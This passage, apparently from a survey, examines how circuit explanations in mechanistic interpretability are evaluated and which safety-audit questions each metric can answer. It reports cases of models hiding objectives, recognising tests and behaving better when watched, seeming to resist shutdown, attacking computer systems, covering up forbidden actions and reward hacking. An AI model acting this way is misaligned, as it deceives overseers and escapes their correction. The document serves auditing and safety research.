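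All these proofs needed people to work out the explanation and translate it into mathematics. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a network that learns one set of features to reconstruct activations in many layers at once. The proof moves through the model layer by layer. If ε_l is the largest possible error after layer l, then

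ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + (new error in layer l),

where K_l is the most by which layer l can magnify a difference in its input. If every K_l were 2, an error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 after ten layers, even if no layer added any new error.

Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof approximates each neuron's response using only its strongest feature. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, that feature accounted for 30% of the total strength of the features acting on a neuron. Penalising overlap during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The resulting bounds are informative about single MLP layers, but still not about the accuracy of the whole model.

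### Cost and computational hardness

Guarantees that cover every input are the hardest to scale. So far, verifiers have certified circuits in small image classifiers, and useful compact proofs exist only for tiny networks trained on mathematical tasks. Statistical methods already work on GPT-2 small because they need only repeated runs. Testing 1,000 subsets of the data takes Anani and colleagues only about 2.4 times as long as a single discovery run, because they score each image once and reuse the scores. This shortcut would not work for a method such as ACDC, where each removal depends on the previous ones.

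Faster computers won't remove all of these limits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied circuits in networks made only of MLP layers. They showed that it is NP-complete to find a circuit with at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a single input. This means a proposed circuit is easy to check by running it once, but no known method can always find one efficiently. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists.

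Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every input is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit requires showing that it matches on all of them. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference in difficulty helps explain why circuits often look faithful on a test set but fail on other inputs.

The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, and there is no efficient way to guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues did find an efficient method for quasi-minimal circuits, the weakest of the four grades of minimality, in which only one component has to be essential. They argue that ACDC and similar algorithms succeed mostly at this easier task, which would explain why published circuits contain so many removable parts.

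Checking for backups is also feasible if the set of candidate neurons is small. The computation needed to find out whether any combination of them can be ablated without changing the output grows exponentially only with the number of candidates, however large the rest of the network is.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier than the worst case. For some of their small classifiers, Hadad and colleagues found circuits that they proved were the smallest possible. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far suggests they don't. For single inputs, they suggest translating the search into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing software often solves well even though its worst case is just as hard.

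## Which safety questions each metric can answer

Someone reviewing a language model before release can't wait for a compact proof and often doesn't need one. How much evidence a circuit explanation needs depends on the question. Asking why the model lied to a particular user concerns one input, while asking whether anything in the model could make it lie concerns every component and every input. The table lists five questions a safety reviewer might ask and the measurements that help answer each.

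| Question | Measurements that help | Measurements that help little on their own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did the model do this in one incident? | Interventions on that input in the original model, compared with random ones | Average faithfulness, circuit size, stability on other prompts |
| Does it contain a given harmful mechanism? | Interventions on each step of the mechanism, and behaviour it predicts on new inputs | A high faithfulness score, readable labels |
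| Does it lack one? | Completeness tests, worst-case tests and proofs, plus trials on models with planted mechanisms | An unsuccessful search, average scores, small circuits |
| Will the explanation hold in deployment? | Transfer to new kinds of prompt, adversarial inputs, correct predictions of failures | Held-out prompts from the same templates, agreement between repeated searches |
| Can we remove the behaviour without side effects? | Completeness under knockouts, and damage to other tasks | Sufficiency scores, minimality |

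### Explaining one incident

Explaining an incident means claiming that the model would have acted differently if something had been different. If a reviewer suspects that a model gave a wrong answer because a feature for harmful intent was active, they can suppress that feature in the original model, on the same input, and see whether the answer changes. They can then do the same with random features that were equally active. If the answer changes only when the suspected feature is suppressed, that feature was a cause. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether a second search would return the same circuit or whether the circuit works on other prompts.

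If nothing changes, the reviewer learns much less, because a backup may have taken over. A positive result also leaves room for other causes.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2025) ran this kind of test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They collected 129 two-choice questions that the model answered correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. They traced the drop to features that detect harm, which interact with a refusal feature to reduce the model's attention to the right answer. Suppressing that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss. An ordinary attribution graph would not have shown this mechanism, because it holds attention patterns fixed.

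An attribution graph explains one word, but an AI agent may write thousands of words and call several tools before it does something wrong. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. Der, Kamath and Thompson therefore averaged the residual stream over each turn of the conversation and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages.

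In one example, a model wrongly claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, but the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for picking out a given turn from a set of ten (74%, against 95% for ordinary features). An investigator can use a feature like this to decide where to look, but its role still needs a causal test.

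Sometimes the investigator doesn't need a circuit at all. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that his team investigated a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself and found that it was confused. When studying models that resist shutdown, the team also looked for a minimal change to the prompt that would stop the behaviour. Editing the prompt is also a causal test, and it leaves the network unchanged.

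### Showing that a harmful mechanism is present

One well-supported example is enough to show that a mechanism exists, but the mechanism has to be the model's own. If a reviewer prunes a model until it does something harmful, the resulting circuit could score very well even though the pruning search created the mechanism, as in Drori's nonsense task. So the reviewer also has to show that the circuit's parts play the same roles in the full model, and that the mechanism predicts the full model's behavior on new prompts.

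A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. If a probe can tell deceptive answers from honest ones, the activations contain information that separates them, but only an intervention can show that the model uses that information.

Planted mechanisms allow a fairer test of the reviewers. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, to please the reward models that grade answers during training, and asked four teams to investigate without telling them what the defect was. After investigating freely, the teams received one of the 52 strange behaviours the model had learned and had to explain its root cause. The team that could only query the model failed to find the objective. In a later comparison of eight techniques, analysing the training data and analysing autoencoder features worked best, so interpretability alone doesn't explain the other teams' success.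 Anthropic had also planted the objective partly through training documents, which probably made it easier to trace than one that arose unintentionally.

A newer tool describes activations in ordinary language instead of identifying circuits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together, one to turn an activation into a text description and the other to rebuild the activation from that text. Auditing agents with this tool did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to that model's training data. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

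The training rewards accurate rebuilding of the activation but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A description could therefore rebuild an activation well and still mislead its reader, a weakness that faithfulness scores share, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. The method also doesn't explain the steps between the belief and the answer, which is the purpose of a circuit.

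### Showing that a mechanism is absent

It is much harder to show that a mechanism is absent, because the claim covers every part of the model and every input. A completeness test can only expose a missing component that is active on the prompts tested, so it would miss a mechanism that activates only on a rare trigger. An adversarial search looks for the trigger, but if it finds nothing, the search may just have been poor. A reviewer needs evidence both that the explanation includes everything that matters and that this remains true on inputs nobody sampled.

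Average scores can't rule out rare failures. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it behaves well on all of n random prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 prompts without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A model that answers ten million prompts a day could then still fail up to about 10,000 times a day.

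Even this assumes that the test prompts resemble real use, and a model may be able to distinguish the two. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour was unexpectedly 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then found a direction in the model's activations that represented "this is a test". When the team subtracted this direction as the model ran, the misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%.

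This is the clearest case so far of work on a model's internals overturning a claim that a behaviour was absent. But the 8% is uncertain. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the tests. It could also be lower, because altering activations can cause bad behaviour that the unaltered model wouldn't show. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work.

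Trials with planted mechanisms can show how much an unsuccessful search is worth. Suppose a reviewer gives a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit would find one 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is

(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 2.7%.

If the audit would find only 20% of such objectives, the chance is still 8.2%. It is hard to know which detection rate applies, since real mechanisms may be harder to find than planted ones. A post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that auditing before release can catch an "overt saboteur", a model trained to sabotage the company openly. We can't infer from that result how often an audit would catch a subtle one.

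Formal proofs don't require estimating a detection rate, but useful ones exist only for small networks or small regions of input. So no current measurement justifies saying without qualification that a large language model lacks a mechanism. A reviewer can report what the auditors searched for, where they searched, and how often the same search finds planted examples.

### Relying on an explanation in deployment

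An explanation that held on a thousand test prompts may fail in deployment because the inputs or the model change. Transfer tests and adversarial searches can check whether it holds on new inputs, as long as they include the kinds of prompts users will send. Most published circuits explain how a model chooses a single word after a short text, so even a perfect transfer score between IOI templates is weak evidence that an explanation will hold in a long session with tools. A statistical guarantee computed on one mix of prompts also doesn't apply to another.

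Companies update deployed models, and a circuit found in one version is only a hypothesis about the next. A reviewer can repeat the causal tests on the new version, which takes less work than finding the circuit again.

The best evidence is a correct prediction about an unfamiliar kind of input, as with the bracket-counting model, because the reviewer also learns of a specific failure before users encounter it.

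There may also be no single explanation that holds everywhere. In a reply to Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a mathematician asks whether small regions, each with its own valid explanation, could cover all the relevant data even if no global explanation exists. The separate subject–verb agreement circuits for different templates look a little like this. If this were common, a reviewer would need to know which explanation, if any, applies to a given prompt.

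### Removing a behaviour

Before removing a behaviour, a reviewer needs to know whether other components can produce it when the circuit is gone, as backup heads did when the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small were knocked out. The reviewer can test this by knocking out the circuit in the full model and looking for prompts on which the behaviour survives.

A faithfulness score covers only the task being tested, so the side effects of changing a circuit need a separate test. Even a small circuit may contain heads or neurons that serve many other tasks. In the harm experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing one refusal feature restored the model's accuracy on questions that came with a statement of harmful intent. Making that change permanent might also weaken refusals that the model ought to make. To check, a developer would need to measure refusals on other requests, as well as general ability.

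Circuit connections may help researchers choose where to intervene. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026 that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering it will change the model's behaviour. A readable label isn't enough to predict this. Arora and colleagues steered neurons labelled "state", and the model's answer didn't change.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

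A circuit also has to be more useful than simpler methods. The best tool for suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests was a steering vector, a direction added to or subtracted from the activations. The team got it by contrasting a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although researchers had spent years developing them partly to find cleaner directions.

Nanda and colleagues had also predicted that a probe built from a few readable autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe. It mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. They were useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. For instance, researchers used them to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and that models sometimes plan ahead.

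These comparisons test features used one at a time or in small sets, so they don't show that circuits are useless. A probe can detect that a model represents a prompt as a likely test, but it doesn't show how that representation changes the answer, which a reviewer may need to know to repair the model. If the reviewer only wants an alarm, a probe is probably the better choice, and the relevant measurements are how many real cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

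### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers disagree about how much effort should go into full explanations of neural networks. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now starts from a safety problem, picks a "proxy task" it can measure on current models, and tries the simplest methods first. A proxy task might be finding a hidden goal that other researchers planted, or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

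Their best argument comes from their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how much a smaller error mattered. Perfect reconstruction would have been very useful but looked unattainable. The team learned far more from trying to put the autoencoders to use. They also argue that self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, makes the results of causal experiments hard to interpret.

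On this view, a circuit with a faithfulness score of 0.95 that doesn't help anyone find the planted goal is less useful than one with a score of 0.6 that does. Faithfulness and size are still useful for developing a method, but they can't establish that it works. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that proxy tasks have a weakness too. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model's note to itself that it should lie now, would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

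Anthropic's team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim was previously to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic science on how models think and generalise.

The case for this shift rests on the behavior of recent models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a model's written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems, so inspecting activations directly is more urgent. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey says that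 investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which parts of the context drove its decision.

Given these priorities, causal tests on single transcripts matter more than faithfulness averaged over a task. For monitoring, detection rates on misbehaviour that the model doesn't put into words are especially useful. Completeness over the whole network matters less, since an investigator can explain why a model attacked a server without knowing how it writes poetry.

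In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse models at OpenAI, defends the older goal of full understanding as his personal view. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives sketchy and possibly misleading evidence. Full understanding would be like using a proper debugger, and it would help most with questions that a model's behaviour can't settle, such as whether it is scheming. He also argues that future AI will differ greatly from today's models, and that developers can't tell when a safety method is about to stop working unless they know why it works.

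Gao argues that ambitious work does get feedback. One of his preferred tests is causal scrubbing, which replaces each activation with one from another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the bracket circuit's last head uses only the average bracket signal, replacing its input with the input from another program with the same average shouldn't reduce performance. He says every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones and gradually make them stricter. As an example of progress, he points out that the circuits in sparse models still work under mean ablation with averages taken over the whole training distribution, a slightly harder test than using averages from the task alone.

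When two methods both score zero, the score leaves plenty of room for improvement but doesn't show which method is better. Researchers have to compare them using weaker metrics, which so far have often ranked circuits wrongly. Gao recognises a related problem with incentives, because a stricter test makes new circuits look less impressive than old ones. He says the field should reward rigour more.

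The harder objection is that full understanding may be impossible. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, from AI Frontiers, argues that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A commenter on Gao's post says that answering even one specific question perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter thinks a good approximate argument is a more realistic goal, but finds it unclear how pursuing one would differ from pragmatic interpretability.

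The announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* says that Gao's team aims to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and that its method is too expensive for pretraining frontier models. The team hasn't yet scaled the method past tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Cammarata is more hopeful about ordinary models, since he thinks their neurons are already readable. His work has attracted interest at OpenAI, which has discussed acquiring or partnering with his employer, Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

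The pragmatists have the better evidence on explaining incidents and finding planted goals, because they can point to real audits in which partial understanding was enough. Gao's case is strongest on showing that a model lacks a harmful mechanism and on questions about future models, where success on today's proxy tasks is least informative. But even if researchers fully understood a model as capable as GPT-3, they would still have to test whether what they had learned applied to a larger model before concluding that the larger one lacks a harmful mechanism.

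## Combining the metrics into one judgement

A reviewer who has measured a circuit in several ways still has to decide whether to rely on it, and the measurements often disagree. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, finds no consensus on how to assess whether an explanation is complete, minimal or generalisable. The reviewer can add the scores together, plot them against each other, set a minimum for each, or match each measurement to the claim it supports, and this choice can change which circuit is judged best.

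### Choosing between two circuits

Suppose two searches return different circuits for the same task, with the invented scores below. Compactness is the share of the model's edges that the circuit leaves out. Stability is the average overlap between the circuits that repeated searches return. The worst case is the circuit's score on the worst prompt an adversarial search could find.

| Measure | Circuit A | Circuit B |
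| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Compactness | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Stability | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Worst case | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by its importance and adds the results. With weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, circuit A wins:

- A: 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.79
- B: 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.73

With equal weights, B wins by 0.74 to 0.59. If faithfulness and compactness are weighted equally, and the other two measures are too, A wins whenever faithfulness and compactness together get more than about 71% of the total weight. Measuring the circuits more carefully won't settle whether their share should be above or below 71%.

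The scale used to score a metric can also change the result. A keeps 10% of the model's edges and B keeps 40%. A researcher might reasonably score compactness on a logarithmic scale, with 0.25 for each tenfold reduction in edges. A then scores 0.25 for compactness and B about 0.10, and their combined scores tie at 0.53 under the same weights that favoured A before.

A trade-off curve compares circuits without weighting the measures. A circuit is left off the curve only if another circuit is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. MIB's area measures summarise such a curve for faithfulness and size. A and B both stay on the curve, since each scores higher than the other on two measures. A third circuit with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 would be left off, because B scores higher on all four. But this method rarely narrows the choice to one circuit, and the empty circuit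 always stays on the curve because no other circuit is more compact.

Minimum thresholds can produce a decision. If a circuit must score at least 0.5 in the worst case, A fails with its score of 0.2, however faithful it is and however the measures are weighted. This is appropriate if a bad failure would be intolerable, so evaluators should base the threshold on the safety question. But a minimum of 0.65 on every measure would also rule out B, whose compactness score is too low. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that proposes judging methods on five dimensions, acknowledges that thresholds may lack theoretical grounding.

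Circuits that score close to a threshold also take more tests to judge. According to *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), the number of tests needed to certify a claim grows as the inverse square of the score's distance from the threshold. If the minimum for faithfulness is 0.80, a circuit that scores 0.81 would need about 25 times as many tests as one that scores 0.85.

A structured argument starts from the claim someone wants to make. The 0.95 supports the claim that A's components can produce the behaviour on ordinary prompts, provided that random circuits of the same size score much lower. It is irrelevant to whether A explains the model's behaviour on unusual prompts, and the 0.2 counts against that claim. A might be good enough for studying ordinary cases while B is the better basis for a monitor, so there is no need to rank them overall.

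The form of the claim also determines how much evidence it needs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* notes that one example proves that some circuit of at most k components is sufficient. Proving that no smaller circuit is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller one. A's compactness of 0.9 is therefore good evidence for the first kind of claim but almost none for the second.

Structured arguments take judgement, so two reviewers may disagree about whether the evidence fits the claim. Nobody can write such arguments by hand for thousands of circuits, so automated searches need some kind of score.

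### Why combined scores invite gaming

A search that optimises a score will find the easiest way to raise it. For example, a method that always returns the empty circuit scores 1 on compactness and stability and 0 on the other two metrics, so it gets 0.5 under either set of weights. With equal weights, that is only 0.09 less than circuit A.

A search can inflate its scores in ways that are harder to notice than returning an empty circuit, which nobody would accept. It can raise stability by including the same few heads regardless of the data, or raise an uncapped faithfulness score by leaving out heads that work against the right answer. Drori's pruned circuits show the danger of optimising even two quantities, size and loss.

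*MechRL* (2026), which trains reinforcement learning agents to search for circuits, treats the problem as reward hacking and applies three checks. The circuit should contain the components that people had already identified, ablating it should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size should do much worse. These checks are useful because the reward didn't include them. If a developer added them, the agents would start optimising them too.

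Thresholds don't prevent gaming, because a researcher who tries enough random seeds will probably find a poor circuit that passes by luck. The best protection is for researchers to keep one test out of the circuit search, choose its threshold in advance, and report how many circuits they tried.

### Six measurements in one toolkit

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitKIT, a toolkit that computes six diagnostics and reports them side by side.

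| Diagnostic | What CircuitKIT computes |
| --- | --- |
| Causal patching | Faithfulness when everything outside the circuit takes its values from a corrupted prompt |
| Ablation | Faithfulness when zeros or averages replace everything outside the circuit |
| Stability | Overlap and rank correlation between circuits found on different samples |
| Robustness | How much the patching score changes when the prompts are paraphrased or altered in other ways |
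| Baselines | Comparison with random circuits, and with the components that have the largest weights |
| Generalisation | The score on a related task divided by the score on the original one |

An optional seventh diagnostic measures whether editing the model through the circuit has a consistent effect when discovery is repeated. It combines three scores using a harmonic mean, so one low score sharply lowers the result. For the invented circuits, a harmonic mean is 0.38 for A and 0.72 for B. Seth and colleagues haven't yet measured this diagnostic at scale.

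Their results show how much information a single score can leave out. They compared six discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. One of them, CD-T, splits each activation into a part that is relevant to the answer and a part that isn't. Its circuit scored 0.89 for patching and 1.00 for ablation, while EAP-IG's scored 1.00 and 0.70. Averaging the two scores would put CD-T first. But EAP-IG's 15 highest-ranked components included nine of the 15 standard IOI heads, and CD-T's included none.

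The low overlap is a reason to investigate, and a reader who saw only the average would have missed it. But it doesn't show that CD-T was wrong. Twelve of its 15 components were MLP blocks, and Wang and colleagues' circuit consists only of attention heads, so overlap with their list can't show whether CD-T was right to choose those blocks.

Patching and ablation faithfulness also diverged across models. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on two tasks in six models. Patching scores ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, and ablation scores from 0.24 to 1.00. Gemma 2 (2B) had both a perfect patching score and the lowest ablation score on the IOI task.

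The high patching scores are less impressive because the circuits are so large. For IOI in Llama 3.2 (1B), the circuit kept 371 of 528 nodes, or about 70%. Its stability was 0.83, but two random selections of 70% of the nodes would have a Jaccard index of about 0.54. A stability threshold of 0.5 would therefore be meaningless for circuits this large, though demanding for small ones.

The most worrying disagreement involved a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It recovered 85% of the refusal behaviour under patching but scored −2.61 under zero ablation, because the isolated circuit leaned towards complying. A tool that reported negative scores as zero would have hidden this reversal.

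Seth and colleagues also tested whether faithfulness predicts how useful a circuit is. They used ten ways of ranking components to decide which 30% of Llama 3.2 (3B) to delete, then tested the model on yes/no questions. Rankings with higher patching faithfulness tended to leave the model less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.78). When they instead used the rankings to choose which parts to store at lower numerical precision, patching faithfulness did not predict accuracy, but ablation faithfulness did (0.73).

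In the pruning experiment, giving patching faithfulness a negative weight would have worked better for someone who wanted to prune the model, so a weight chosen for one use can be wrong for another. The result comes from one model, one task and one random seed, so it doesn't show that faithful circuits are generally bad for pruning.

### Mechanistic Validity and its verdict on IOI

Mechanistic Validity, a framework published online in 2026, comes closest to a structured argument. It groups 27 criteria into five types of validity. Its *Case Study* of the IOI circuit gives a verdict for each type.

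| Type of validity | Question | Verdict on IOI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construct | Is the mechanism a clearly defined concept? | Partial |
| Measurement | Can we trust the instruments? | Partial |
| Internal | Do these components carry out the computation? | Causally suggestive |
| External | Does the claim hold beyond the tested conditions? | Weak |
| Interpretive | Does the evidence justify the story told about it? | Strong |

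A reviewer should check the test itself before drawing a causal conclusion from it. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* gives the example of a test that swaps a supposed variable between prompts and predicts the new answer correctly 48% of the time. Swapping a random direction works 44% of the time, so the 48% result is weak evidence that the variable exists.

The framework replaces an overall score with five tiers, from "Proposed" to "Validated". Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* argues that a score such as 0.73 would imply more precision than the evidence supports. The IOI circuit's overall verdict is "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported", which places it between the second and third tiers. The circuit passes the necessity and sufficiency tests, and the account of its steps is coherent. But the case study found no test of whether ablating the circuit damages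 unrelated tasks, no confidence interval for the 87% figure, and no evidence ruling out other circuits.

That list of gaps is useful, but "approaching" seems generous. Under the rules in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3*, a claim drops back to the second tier if its sufficiency depends on the ablation method, and the case study acknowledges that IOI's sufficiency does. So passing the missing tests on other tasks wouldn't be enough to raise the verdict.

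In places, the case study also mistakenly treats its main number, 87%, as the drop in performance when the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues' 87% is the performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Elsewhere, the case study reports that removing one Name Mover Head lowers the logit difference by about 1.2, but Wang and colleagues ablated all three and saw a drop of only 5%, or about 0.2.

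Two reviewers could also reach different verdicts by following different pages of Mechanistic Validity. *The Five Validity Types* ranks "Triangulated" below "Mechanistically supported", while the pages for individual tiers rank it above. *The Five Validity Types* also reports that no published paper has reached the top tier, but *Verdict Tier 5* lists a published explanation of modular addition in a small transformer as having reached it.

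In Mechanistic Validity's framework, more evidence of one type can't compensate for a lack of another, which blocks the kind of compensation that let circuit A win. *Design Principles* concludes that nobody can game the framework, but a researcher can still choose the most favourable ablation or prompts for each criterion. The framework also relies on numerical thresholds. For example, *How to Choose an Instrument* counts a Jaccard index of 0.5 between circuits from two different kinds of method as strong agreement, a threshold that two random circuits the size of the one in Llama 3.2 would pass.

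### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science to decide which of two competing explanations to prefer. They require every explanation to be falsifiable and to trace a causal chain. Among explanations that qualify, they put most weight on simplicity, on success with data that researchers didn't have when they formed the explanation, and on being hard to vary. To judge the last of these for an explanation E, they use the function

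hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. E passes if no small change to it would raise hv. Suppose someone defends the IOI explanation by adding "except in sentences about kisses or necklaces". The exception makes the explanation more complex. If it improves the fit by less than it adds in complexity, hv falls and the original explanation was better. If it improves the fit by more, the original was too easy to vary.

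This formula is also a weighted sum, and the choice of complexity measure implicitly sets the weights. Measuring complexity by the number of components instead of the length of a written description could change which explanation scores best. Several explanations can also meet the criterion at once, so it may not identify a single best one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate methods rather than individual circuits. They find that circuit analysis produces falsifiable causal explanations but rarely explains several behaviours with the same parts or derives general laws. They consider compact proofs promising because these directly reward both accuracy and simplicity.

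### Axioms for the steps of an algorithm

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes formal tests for explanations that describe a whole algorithm. The researcher writes the explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network. One function translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates the symbols back into activations. The four main axioms test the program both one step at a time and over all the steps up to a given point.

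| What must match | One step | All steps so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The internal state, once translated | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| The network's output, after the program replaces part of the network | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Each axiom allows an error rate ε, which researchers estimate by counting failures on test inputs. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to an existing explanation of modular addition and to a new explanation of a transformer that decides whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)". According to the new explanation, the transformer's first block identifies the clauses and its second tests possible assignments.

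Testing each step separately isn't enough because errors can accumulate. The whole chain gives the right internal state whenever every step does, so its error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. With a 5% error rate per step, a chain of ten steps could be wrong up to 50% of the time, and at 20 steps the bound reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the original evidence for the modular addition explanation resembled the single-step tests but didn't test the chain.

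These axioms require a program with a defined result at each step, so a list of edges can't pass or fail them. They are a good test of whether an algorithm has been found, but they are hard to apply to most published circuits. Both tested models were small transformers trained on a single task.

### Predictions registered in advance

The Predict–Intervene–Validate procedure, from Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, which appeared at a 2026 conference, deals more directly with gaming. It has three stages:

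1. Derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it, and only then generate the test data.
2. Intervene on the mechanism at several strengths, with controls.
3. Test whether the claim still holds in new conditions without readjusting any settings.

Bugaud applied this approach to a claim about Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network. The claim concerned dimensions of a network's internal state that don't vary with the input. Blind predictions on 300 new networks had an AUROC of 0.97, and all 393 interventions broke the mechanism as expected. More importantly, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed thresholds that Bugaud had registered beforehand, which makes passing those thresholds much better evidence for the hypotheses that did.

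The procedure is designed for claims about populations of networks, so someone studying one circuit in one language model would have to adapt it. They could use new prompts instead of new networks in the first stage, but this wouldn't show whether the mechanism exists in other models.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that even good scores can't support a causal claim unless researchers state the assumptions it depends on. For instance, patching a head might change the answer through a parallel route that is normally inactive. Lin and Liu ask researchers to say whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

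For IOI, they list three assumptions: that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. They cite a later paper to criticise Wang and colleagues for never addressing the second assumption. But Wang and colleagues' completeness tests and work on backup heads had already dealt with part of the problem.

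Lin and Liu's evidence that researchers neglect assumptions is weaker than it first appears. One person examined ten deliberately chosen papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Lin and Liu report that two people found no such section in 30 papers either, but those two used only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which don't show what sections a paper has. The evidence that papers lack these sections therefore comes only from the first ten. Depending on how disagreements were settled, 19 to 26 of the 30 abstracts treated a metric as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions.

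### Which schemes have judged real circuits

| Scheme | Form of the judgement | Tried on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanistic Validity | A tier, with the gaps named | IOI and other published claims |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Ratings for each virtue | Four kinds of method |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Error rates for each axiom | Two small transformers |
| Bugaud | Pass or fail at thresholds set in advance | Elman networks |
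| Lin and Liu | A list of assumptions and tests | An audit of papers, with a sketch for IOI |

Only Mechanistic Validity has given a full verdict on a circuit from a language model, and it based that verdict on published results. Nobody has shown that circuits with better verdicts under any of these schemes are more reliable in later use. One could test this by applying a scheme to the InterpBench models, whose circuits are known, and checking whether wrong circuits get worse verdicts.

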